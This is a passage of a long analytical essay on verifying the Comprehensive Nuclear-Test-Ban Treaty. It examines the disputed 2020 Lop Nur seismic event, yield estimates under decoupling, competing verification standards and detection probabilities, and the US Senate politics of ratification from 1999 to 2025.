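On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. DiNanno also said China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not say the 2020 test was that large.

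The CTBTO replied the same day that the IMS had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*, 2026). The station is about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from the test site, according to Connecticut Public (2026). The CTBTO then confirmed two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said that it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

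In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the organization mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The statements are compatible, because an event too small to classify does not count as one with the characteristics of a test. But both came with background notes describing the IMS as a system "to ensure that no nuclear test explosion goes undetected", which a threshold of 500 tons contradicts. Yeaw emphasized this difference.

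#### Estimating the yield

The National Research Council gives a formula for explosions in hard rock at Lop Nur and in similar regions, where the yield is in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

For magnitude 2.75, the logarithm of the yield is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27, so the yield is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons. The slope, 0.75, describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield. It fits past tests above about a kiloton, a range in which countries buried larger tests deeper.

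Below magnitude 4, the council uses a slope of 1.0 because a tester would probably bury a tiny explosion deeper than the original slope implies. With this slope, the same magnitude corresponds to 20 tons. The State Department's estimate falls between the yields from the two slopes. Ford quotes Yeaw as estimating 10 tons if the event was a nuclear explosion fully coupled to hard rock, or 5 tons if it was a conventional one. Osugi reports NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tons.

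| Estimate | No concealment | Decoupled in hard rock | Decoupled in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with slope 0.75 | 5 tons | 110 to 220 tons | 380 tons |
| Formula with slope 1.0 | 20 tons | 400 to 800 tons | 1,400 tons |
| State Department | 10 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 700 tons |
| NORSAR | 3 to 15 tons | 60 to 600 tons | 210 to 1,050 tons |

The council defines the decoupling factor by the size of the waves. This factor equals the reduction in apparent yield only when the slope is 1.0, which is another reason to treat the top row as a lower estimate. Yeaw himself said it was "impossible to tell" the yield from the seismic reading, because nobody outside China would know the decoupling factor.

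All these figures extrapolate beyond the evidence. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake and tsunami education group in California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. The 2020 event was more than two magnitude units smaller than the weakest of them, so its seismic waves were over a hundred times smaller.

Different organisations also calculate magnitude differently, and Yeaw did not say which scale he was using. For a larger event in the region about 80 minutes later, Kitov gives a magnitude of 3.87 from the treaty organization's bulletin, while the US Geological Survey recorded what is evidently the same event as 4.1. With a slope of 1.0, that difference alone would raise an estimated yield by about 70 per cent.

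The salt column may not apply to Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez say in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site is suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but salt on a dry lake bed does not show what lies hundreds of metres down. According to the council's appendix, the test site lacks the thick salt that decoupling needs, and Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

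#### Was it an explosion?

Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which the charges go off in a rapid series. NORSAR independently found a small signal at the same time. Liang reports that NORSAR agreed that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be in an explosion. But it added that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one high-quality station has recorded it. NORSAR could not confirm or refute the accusation.

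Sources interpret the second tremor differently. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an August analysis from a German foreign policy institute, suggests that it was the cavity collapsing 12 seconds after the explosion. According to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), closely spaced tremors can come from an explosion and a collapse, but also from earthquakes.

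The published locations make the collapse theory harder to accept. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, whereas an explosion and the collapse of its cavity should be in the same place. This is not decisive, because NORSAR warned that the data do not fix the location precisely. But the same uncertainty undermines SWP's statement that the event was directly beneath the test site. Osugi places the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 kilometres from the site.

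Even if the event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the tremors. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be too large for the chemical explosions used in legal weapons experiments. That argument is circular because the yield was that large only if China decoupled the explosion, and the seismic data do not show that it did.

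#### Evidence beyond the seismic record

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. China could have tested in another part of the site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible signs. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive material from the event.

Kitov took the date from news reports that left the time zone unclear, so the search applied the matching technique to IMS data from 21 to 23 June. It found 12 possible events in the region on 22 June, compared with one in the official bulletin. Across the three days, most of the candidates occurred during working hours, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity, which suggested mining and other industry. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test, and analysts would still need to review them. The search shows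 how easily a small explosion could go unnoticed among ordinary events there.

The American case also relies on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. Ford finds the case highly credible, partly because officials claimed to know about China's preparations, which seismometers could not have detected. He also cites a 2020 US compliance report, written before the alleged test, which said that China used explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur and frequently blocked data from its IMS stations. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests. These reports make the accusation more plausible, but their information all comes from the government that made it.

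China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. SWP takes the charge seriously but describes the available evidence as inconclusive. The public data show that a small seismic event occurred in the region, but they do not show that it was an explosion, nuclear or otherwise.

An inspection might not have settled the question either. The National Research Council thought inspectors would probably find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tons if they knew precisely where to look and nobody obstructed them. The largest circular area allowed for an inspection is about 36 kilometres across, too small to include both of the CTBTO's locations.

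Better data on the tremors probably already exist. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration has a large network of seismometers and that Chinese seismologists "surely" have recordings that would help. Outsiders have little access to that network, so in this case China's control of the data is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of instruments.

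## How much verification is enough

Supporters and opponents of the treaty could have agreed on what seismometers can detect and still disagreed about whether the ban was verifiable, because they applied different standards. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification separates the question of what the instruments can do from the question of how much cheating would matter militarily, and seismologists can answer only the first.

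### Three standards and one hidden test

Verification is adequate if the risk of getting caught discourages most cheating and any remaining cheating is tolerable. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the early test ban talks, the Eisenhower administration accepted a similar standard in 1958. Its scientific advisers reportedly persuaded it that monitoring could deter evasion without guaranteeing detection.

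Effective verification sounds stricter. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for Ronald Reagan in the 1980s, said it meant that if the other side broke a treaty "in any militarily significant way", the United States could detect this "in time to respond effectively" and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) adds that Secretary of State James Baker later extended the standard to patterns of marginal violations, even if they pose no immediate risk.

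The strictest standard requires monitoring to detect every breach of the zero-yield limit, however small. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* points out that the Nitze-Baker standard does not require such certainty. But the Arms Control Association's *An American Tragedy* accused Republican senators of calling the treaty unverifiable simply because seismometers cannot detect tests below a certain size.

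Suppose a state explodes 100 tons in a cavity and nobody notices.

| Standard | Verdict on the undetected 100-ton test |
|---|---|
| Adequate verification | Passes if the state ran a serious risk of getting caught and gained little |
| Effective verification | Passes if the test brought no militarily significant advantage, alone or as part of a series |
| Detection of every breach | Fails |

Whether verification is effective depends partly on who carries out the test. Ford makes a similar point about a proposed treaty to stop countries from producing bomb material. In 2009 China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, and secretly making material for 30 more would not have entirely upset the strategic balance. Material for one or two weapons would matter a great deal in a country that had none.

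Jon Kyl's 1999 definition of effective verification was close to Nitze's, but he considered even very small tests militarily significant, so in practice he was asking for a system that could detect nearly every breach.

Research could still make the 100-ton test harder to hide. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help recognise decoupled tests. Success would strengthen the case that verification is adequate or effective, but it would not satisfy anyone who insists on catching every breach.

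### What a state can learn from small tests

The National Research Council's 2012 review describes what a state could plausibly achieve with underground tests of different sizes. In an implosion weapon, conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear core. A boosted weapon adds a little fusion fuel to increase the yield, and a thermonuclear weapon gets much of its energy from fusion. Safety tests check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive is accidentally set off at a single point.

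| Yield | Could a state hide it? | What a less experienced state could do | What an experienced state could also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Gain experience with weapons physics | Run safety tests, check some unboosted designs, study some problems in existing warheads |
| 1 to 100 tons | Possibly, depending on the place | Run safety tests, work on unboosted designs | Develop low-yield weapons |
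| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Less likely, unless it muffles the explosion | Improve implosion designs, gain confidence in some small weapons | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton, check some untested implosion designs |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely | Begin work on low-yield boosted weapons | Develop and fully test some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | No | Eventually develop boosted and thermonuclear weapons | Test new kinds of strategic weapon |

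The hidden 100-ton test could therefore help Russia or China validate a small weapon, or help a newcomer work on a simple fission bomb, but it could not give any of them a tested modern thermonuclear weapon. The council concluded that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton each before they could confidently deploy strategic weapons unlike any they had tested. It thought a completed IMS and well-funded American intelligence would probably detect such tests, even if the testing country tried to hide them.

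By this reasoning, verification can be effective even if it misses the 100-ton test, provided that only new strategic weapons matter. Opponents could reply that smaller weapons matter too. The council acknowledged that Russia might use low-yield tests to develop battlefield weapons, which could threaten American allies on Russia's borders. But it thought Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from old designs without testing, and it knew of no way that small hidden tests could benefit Russia enough to force the United States to test again.

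Paul Robinson, the former director of Sandia, recalled in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2012), written with Foster and Scheber, that the weapons laboratories had asked in 1995 for permission to test up to a secret limit below one kiloton. They wanted to check that the first stage of a multi-stage weapon still worked. Robinson argued that other countries could now run such experiments undetected and be sure of their arsenals, while American warheads remained in storage, untested.

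The council only partly answered this. Leaders of the American laboratories told it they would rather spend money on stewardship than on hydronuclear experiments, even if they could run them. But hydronuclear experiments are tiny, and the experiments Robinson described may have been much larger.

The two sides also compared the treaty with different alternatives. Robinson compared a United States that does not test with rivals that secretly do. The Arms Control Association compared rivals limited to a few small tests with rivals free to test at any size. The council observed that states could carry out undetectable tests whether or not the treaty was in force. This weakens the claim that the treaty would create the danger from such tests, but it also means that the United States could not rely on the treaty to remove it.

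### Does Russia mean the same thing by zero?

The United States has historically defined a hydronuclear test as one with a nuclear yield below 2 kilograms of TNT, while Russia's limit was 100 kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, classed nuclear energy releases equivalent to less than a ton of TNT as laboratory experiments and left them out of his catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests. Russian experts have said that the Soviet Union carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990. These definitions gave American critics reason to suspect that Russia thought a ban would allow very small explosions.

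The State Department rejected that suspicion in 2011, when it published a list of public statements by the five recognised nuclear powers and concluded that all parties had understood the treaty to prohibit any nuclear yield. In 2016 the five said jointly that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). A government could still accept that wording and deny that a hydronuclear experiment is an explosion.

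The United States once made a similar distinction. During the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, its laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to resolve safety problems in weapons already in production. President Eisenhower ruled that these were not nuclear weapon tests. Their nuclear yield was limited to the equivalent of about a pound of explosive, far below Mikhailov's ton. Still, his ruling shows that a government can produce a nuclear yield and say it has stopped testing.

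Nobody outside Russia can tell with remote sensors whether its weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya have a nuclear yield. The council reported that Russia ran perhaps six a year there. Russian spokesmen said these had no nuclear yield, but the council thought some might have produced less than a ton. Distant sensors would probably detect nothing from an experiment inside a well-designed containment vessel, and even monitors stationed nearby might struggle to tell it from a permitted one.

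The council was more reassuring about the military stakes. It found that hydronuclear tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal but were unlikely to produce new strategic capabilities. Some doubt about what happens at Novaya Zemlya is therefore tolerable under Nitze's standard, but not under one that requires proof of zero yield.

### The chance of getting caught

Monitoring does not have to catch every test to deter a state that needs several. Suppose that each test has a 30 per cent chance of detection and that a weapons programme needs five. The chance that all five escape is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 17 per cent. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore:

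1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 83 per cent

The National Research Council makes the same argument from the point of view of a state that cheats. A state that is 90 per cent confident of hiding one test can be only 81 per cent confident of hiding two and 73 per cent confident of hiding three. To be 90 per cent confident of hiding five tests, it would need to be about 98 per cent confident of hiding each one.

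A state can make detection less likely by testing smaller devices, but it then learns less. For ordinary tests in hard rock across Asia, Europe and North Africa, the council estimated that a state would have to reduce the yield to about a third to cut the chance of detection from 90 to 10 per cent.

The 83 per cent figure holds only if the tests are independent, meaning that hiding one does not change the chance of hiding the next. Tests at a single site may not be independent because they share the same rock, nearby stations and method of concealment. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the method always fails and a 70 per cent chance that it always works, the chance of catching at least one of five tests is still 30 per cent.

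Milder doubts about the method have a smaller effect. Suppose the chance of detecting each test is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on how well the site hides explosions. The average is still 30 per cent, but the chance of detecting at least one of five tests falls to about 69 per cent.

The lack of independence can also help the monitors. A recording of one test makes later tests nearby easier to find, because analysts can search for matching waves. But every party to the treaty has access to IMS data, so a cheating state could also study the record of its first test before deciding whether to risk another.

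A state that needs only one test avoids the added risk of detection that comes with repeated testing. The council's example is a nuclear power confirming that it has fixed a faulty warhead. A new nuclear state might also want to test its first implosion bomb, as the United States did in New Mexico in 1945. Even when a state sets off five explosions, detecting one is not enough if analysts cannot identify it, as with the tremors near Lop Nur.

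### Detection and response

Even certain detection will not deter a government that expects no penalty. Let P be the chance of getting caught, B the benefit of finishing the programme in secret and C the cost of getting caught. If a caught state loses the benefit, cheating pays on average when:

(1 − P) × B > P × C

If the chance of detection (P) is 83 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if its benefit is at least about five times the loss from being caught (C). If other countries would do nothing, C is zero and cheating is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. If the cheat can also keep what it learned from the tests, it may gain even when detection is certain.

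Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the political version of this argument in *After Detection – What?*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961. He argued that a potential violator fears detection only if it expects a response that will leave it worse off. The injured country may find it hard to respond because the evidence is ambiguous, its allies disagree or its voters do not want to pay for new weapons. In the 1930s Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles but did little to stop it.

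People with very different views of arms control have reached similar conclusions about the limits of verification. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, argued that enforcement would be a harder and more important problem than verification in a world without nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* criticized arms agreements for not deterring Soviet violations and cited the SS-25 missile, which it said broke the SALT II agreement. If the charge is right, the United States had detected that violation, so better detection alone would not have helped.

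The most obvious response to a secret nuclear test is to resume testing, but that would harm other countries as well as the violator. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that a resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race, Lederer reported. A government may doubt that its rivals would risk this over one 100-ton explosion.

### Gallagher's argument that politics sets the standard

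*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) examines why governments accept verification for some agreements but not others. It finds that they settle on a system when the important players at home and abroad want the agreement and think the drawbacks of workable verification are acceptable. Opponents of an agreement can block it by demanding verification that others will not accept. The superpowers made such blocking easier by treating verification as a contest, in which each side feared that the other would cheat or use inspections to spy.

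In her later book, *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher extends the history to the Clinton years and argues that compromises and coalitions will continue to shape major agreements. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), Gallagher argues that technical evidence can narrow the range of plausible standards, while politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

#### The 1958 conference of experts

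In July 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Americans to treat this as a purely technical job. He suggested they might report, for example, that an imperfect system had a 75 per cent chance of catching any evasion. But the administration never decided how large an explosion it could safely miss.

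Jacobson and Stein consider that decision essentially political and say that estimates of the monitoring stations needed in the Soviet Union varied so widely largely because it had not been made. One scientist thought ten would be enough. Dulles said more than 24 were needed, and the seismologist Frank Press warned that even 100 might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more. When the National Security Council discussed the subject that spring, it spent about 40 minutes on how a ban would affect the military balance and five on detection.

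Politics also shaped the scientists' technical proposals. Western experts wanted aircraft to collect radioactive debris, while the Soviets said ground stations were sufficient. They were also arguing about how far the Soviet Union would open its airspace. They compromised by relying on a country's own aircraft over its territory. The Americans thought the system needed stations in China, but Washington did not recognise the communist government, so they had to ask for a "worldwide" network without naming China.

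In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth (1998) describes how American and Soviet scientists in this period divided along national lines over instruments, theories and data. If national loyalties can affect how scientists read the evidence, the evidence may constrain politicians less than Daley's summary implies. But politics did not decide everything, since the 1958 experts had little trouble agreeing about sound waves and radio signals.

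#### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over inspections fits Gallagher's argument better. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect some suspicious events on Soviet territory. In 1960 it asked for 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 but told President Kennedy in December 1962 that it would accept two or three. By then the United States was asking for eight to ten, and it lowered its request to seven in early 1963.

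Science partly explains why the American position changed. In August 1962 the chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, said that new detection research made it possible to consider fewer inspections. But Daley notes that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, presented his concession as a way to help Kennedy get a treaty through the Senate, and still maintained that no inspections were needed.

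A misunderstanding made compromise harder. Khrushchev believed, apparently because of private conversations with Dean and Kennedy's science adviser, that the Americans would settle for about three inspections. Dean said he had never offered fewer than eight. By his own account, Khrushchev had already persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to accept three, and he felt betrayed when Washington asked for more. He said domestic and Chinese opposition kept him from making another concession.

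The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. The Americans wanted to start with how inspectors would choose and search a site, while the Soviets wanted to agree on the number of inspections first. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

#### From a threshold to zero

In April 1961 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that would have exempted underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Clinton also considered a ban that allowed very small explosions before he chose zero yield in 1995. Better detection cannot explain that choice, because no network could verify a zero-yield limit.

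The technical advice that influenced the decision was about American warheads. The JASON group of scientists concluded in 1994 that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without hydronuclear tests if it had a robust stewardship programme. According to Robinson, a review committee then advised the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, against allowing the larger experiments the laboratories wanted.

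Banning nuclear explosions of any size made the later argument about verification harder for supporters to win. They had to persuade senators that some breaches did not matter, while opponents could cite any undetectable explosion as proof that the treaty had failed.

#### What would count against Gallagher

Evidence against Gallagher's argument would include an opponent who said in advance how small a test the monitors must detect, and then supported the treaty once they could detect it. It would also include a government that clearly wanted a ban and gave it up only because its instruments weren't good enough, or politicians who applied the same standard whether or not they liked a treaty.

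The United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven after advances in seismology, which is partial evidence of this kind. But Gallagher's argument would also predict that cut, because Kennedy wanted a treaty badly enough to keep looking for a compromise. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, offer mixed evidence from the talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying older limits on underground tests. They found that the talks changed attitudes to Soviet compliance, but also that people misused technical arguments for political purposes.

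A fair test needs evidence of what politicians wanted that is independent of what they said about verification. Otherwise, one could dismiss every strict standard as an excuse and every relaxed one as wishful thinking. Richard Lugar's record of supporting arms treaties makes him a difficult case for Gallagher, though he never said that better verification alone would win his vote.

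## Whether better monitoring changed the politics after 1999

If weak monitoring was the main reason senators rejected the treaty, support should have grown as monitoring improved. The years since 1999 are a rough test of this, because the IMS has gone from a plan to a nearly complete network.

| Date | Certified IMS facilities (of 337) | American position |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 0 | President Clinton asks for approval and the Senate refuses |
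| July 2009 | 247 | President Obama has promised to seek approval |
| February 2011 | 264 | Obama has not asked for a vote |
| July 2026 | 307 | President Trump has threatened to resume testing |

The monitoring network grew under every president, but the American position on the treaty changed with the party in the White House. Experts tried to answer the senators' objections in three reviews.

### The Shalikashvili review

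In January 2000 Clinton and his secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, asked General John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to consult senators and lay the groundwork for another attempt at ratification. In *My Findings and Recommendations to the President*, Shalikashvili (2001) called the job a "low-key, non-partisan review". He delivered his report on 5 January 2001, two weeks before Clinton left office.

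The report, *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, addresses four concerns that senators had raised. Senators asked whether the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, whether cheating could threaten the United States, whether American warheads would stay reliable, and whether it was wise to accept a ban with no end date. Only the question about cheating was mainly about detection.

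To address concerns about cheating, Shalikashvili wanted more money and a higher intelligence priority for monitoring, and faster use of new research. He acknowledged that nobody expected remote sensors to detect tests all the way down to zero yield. He thought his proposal on the treaty's duration would do most to ease that concern: the president and the Senate would jointly review the treaty ten years after ratification and every ten years after that, and the president would be prepared to withdraw if grave doubts remained.

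He also considered two alternatives that critics preferred. One was to renegotiate the treaty so that it expired or allowed small explosions, which he thought was hopeless. During the original talks, the United States and Britain had wanted to allow yields of up to four pounds, Russia 10 tons and France 300 tons, while China wanted an exemption for "peaceful" explosions. Many countries without nuclear weapons would have rejected limits as high as those Russia and France wanted.

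The other alternative was to rely on each country's voluntary moratorium. Shalikashvili wrongly predicted that support for the IMS "would probably wither on the vine" if the United States gave up on ratification. Governments kept paying for the network, and the treaty organization certified more than 300 facilities without American ratification.

That outcome weakened one argument for the treaty, because the United States could get much of the monitoring without joining. Spring's reply for the Heritage Foundation, *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2001), had also suggested separating monitoring from the treaty. He objected to building the IMS before the Senate approved the treaty, but thought the United States could build its own stations or negotiate a separate monitoring agreement.

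Spring gave eight reasons for ignoring Shalikashvili's report, all about American weapons. He still called the treaty unverifiable, but his detailed objections concerned ageing warheads and missiles, the shrinking variety of the arsenal and the need for new designs. He quoted Merri Wood, a weapons designer at Los Alamos, who called maintaining the stockpile without tests "a religious exercise, not science". Jon Kyl said the report recycled arguments that the Senate had already rejected.

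Bleek (2001), in *Shalikashvili Issues Report Supporting Test Ban Treaty*, reported that President-elect George W. Bush already opposed ratification but would continue the testing moratorium. Colin Powell, his choice for secretary of state, had spoken in favour of the treaty, but Donald Rumsfeld, his choice for defense secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, his choice for national security adviser, did not support it. Rumsfeld and the incoming vice president, Dick Cheney, were among the six former defense secretaries who had written to the Senate against the treaty in 1999.

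### The 2002 Academies review

Shalikashvili had asked the National Academy of Sciences in April 2000 to examine the technical questions from the Senate debate. John Holdren of Harvard chaired the 11-member committee. Its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia, and Charles Larson, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. Richard Garwin, who had testified for the treaty, also served. James Schlesinger and John Foster, who had opposed the treaty, reviewed the draft, although the academy did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

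The committee approved its draft in December 2000, but peer review and checks for classified information took until June 2002. The findings became public 18 months after the president who had commissioned the work left office.

The committee judged that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing warheads without tests, provided that the weapons complex had enough money and spent it on the right tasks. According to the extracts in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Scientific Panel Defends CTBT*, the committee found that testing had never been the main way of checking old warheads. Most American tests were for developing new designs. The "stockpile confidence" tests took place only once a year, and all but two used newly produced weapons.

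Statistics also limit what a few tests can prove. Graham and Hafemeister (2009), in *Nuclear Testing and Proliferation*, point out that the United States never tested each type of warhead often enough to measure its reliability with much confidence. A warhead that works only 90 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

To be 90 per cent confident that a warhead works at least 99 per cent of the time, the laboratories would need about 230 tests of that type without a failure. The United States carried out only 1,054 tests of all kinds. Occasional tests could still reveal a serious fault, but they could not prove the very high reliability that some opponents wanted.

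The committee did agree with opponents that stewardship would probably not let the laboratories certify new nuclear components without tests, unless they accepted much less confidence or returned to simpler designs. Supporters saw this limit as a benefit because it would also hold back Russia and China.

Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002) reported that Bush administration officials objected that the treaty was unverifiable and that it would prevent the United States from developing weapons such as low-yield warheads for destroying underground bunkers. The administration had asked for $15.5 million to study such weapons. Better seismometers could have addressed only the objection about verification.

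The committee found that the main technical concerns were "all manageable", and that the worst case without a treaty was far more dangerous to the United States than the worst case of secret testing under one. The academy had not asked the committee whether the treaty was in the national interest overall, and the committee did not answer that question. So Disarmament Diplomacy went too far in reporting that the scientists had found the benefits of joining far outweighed the drawbacks.

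The review did not change the administration's policy. In December 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the administration still opposed the treaty and still observed the moratorium. The administration had no plans to test but wanted to be able to resume testing more quickly. According to Corden, a former American arms control official, Bush never asked the Senate to reconsider.

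### Obama's promise

In Prague on 5 April 2009, President Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". John Kerry, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had already said he would begin building support in both parties. Under Clinton in 1999, the 45 Democrats in the Senate had needed 22 Republican votes, but at their peak in 2009 the Democrats and their allies held 60 seats and needed only seven.

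Finding seven Republican votes was still difficult. None of the four Republicans who had voted for the treaty was still a Republican senator by the end of April 2009. John Chafee had died, Gordon Smith had lost his seat, and James Jeffords and Arlen Specter had left the party.

Kyl, still a senator, responded in October with a Wall Street Journal article, "Why We Need to Test Nuclear Weapons". He wrote that concerns about the age and reliability of American warheads had "only grown" since 1999, and cited Paul Robinson, the former Sandia director. Lewis (2009), in *Jon Kyl Arizona Test Site*, replied that Robinson had already opposed the treaty in 1999, and that everybody else was less worried than before. Spring's objections show that "everybody" is an exaggeration.

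Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thought the best way to persuade sceptics was to argue that the United States would never test again, so other countries should face the same limit. He quoted one convert who called the treaty "a bad idea" whose time had come. This argument works only if monitoring is good enough to make the limit on others worthwhile, but its main premise is that the United States will not resume testing.

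Some prominent Republicans seemed to become more open to the treaty. John McCain, who had voted no in 1999, said during his 2008 presidential campaign that he would take another look at it and wanted to limit testing in a verifiable way, but he never announced that he would vote for it. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, said in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to vote no in 1999 but would be right to vote yes now, because the facts had changed. Shultz had no vote, however, and no senator who opposed the treaty in 1999 seems to have publicly switched sides because of better monitoring.

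### The 2012 review and the vote that never came

The vice president's office and the White House science office asked for an updated technical review, which the National Academies intended to inform the next Senate debate. The committee included Garwin again, Bruce Tarter, who had testified in 1999 as director of Livermore, and Linton Brooks, who had run the nuclear weapons programme under Bush. Lynn Sykes, who had long criticised the opponents' claims about detection, led the seismologists who advised the committee. Foster and Robinson reviewed the draft.

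The National Research Council finished its peer review in March 2011, but clearance again took a long time. The report came out a year later, almost three years after the Prague speech and in a presidential election year.

The National Research Council concluded that American monitoring and the IMS had both become better than experts predicted in 1999, and that stewardship had been more successful than expected. The laboratories had found and fixed significant problems and extended the lives of existing warheads without testing them. The committee described the technical risks of ratifying as "limited". It thought the United States would most plausibly need to test if other countries' nuclear activities required it to build a weapon too different from any it had already tested. In that case, it could withdraw from the treaty.

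These conclusions depended on money and political commitment. Some weapons factories were 50 years old, and the programme for inspecting warheads had not recently collected enough data on ageing. The National Research Council also noted that Congress would have no way to check whether the government was keeping Clinton's six safeguards, and it recommended an annual evaluation. An opponent could accept all the technical findings but doubt that future governments would pay for the work.

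Supporters emphasised the main conclusions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) quoted the finding that the United States could maintain its stockpile "into the foreseeable future" without tests. Foster and Robinson were still arguing against the treaty in 2012, even though they had reviewed the draft.

Obama never asked the Senate to vote on the test ban treaty. New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, occupied the administration and the Senate for much of 2010, and Republicans gained six Senate seats that November. In May 2011 Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the administration would first explain the facts to senators, many of whom had never dealt with the test ban treaty. There was some reason to wait, since supporters had regretted entering the 1999 vote unprepared. But the delay also suggests that the administration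 did not have the votes, and its chances of getting them fell when Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2014 elections.

In September 2016 the Obama administration turned to the UN Security Council, which adopted Resolution 2310 by 14 votes to none, with Egypt abstaining. The resolution urged the remaining countries to ratify the treaty, called on all states not to test and encouraged support for the monitoring system. It did not create a new legal ban or bring the treaty into force. Republican senators complained that Obama was going around the Senate. The resolution let him defend the norm against testing without the 67 Senate votes needed for ratification.

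### From refusing ratification to threatening tests

The Trump administration ended the effort in February 2018. In its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear weapons policy, it said it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the IMS and the data centre in Vienna. It also said it would not resume testing unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it. The administration evidently saw some value in the monitoring system, but that did not persuade it to support the treaty.

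The Washington Post reported in May 2020 that senior officials had discussed carrying out a test, partly to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks. President Joe Biden's administration later supported the treaty but did not ask the Senate to vote on it.

At the end of October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) struggled to work out what he meant. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear test explosions. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these are delivery systems, and the United States regularly tests its own missiles.

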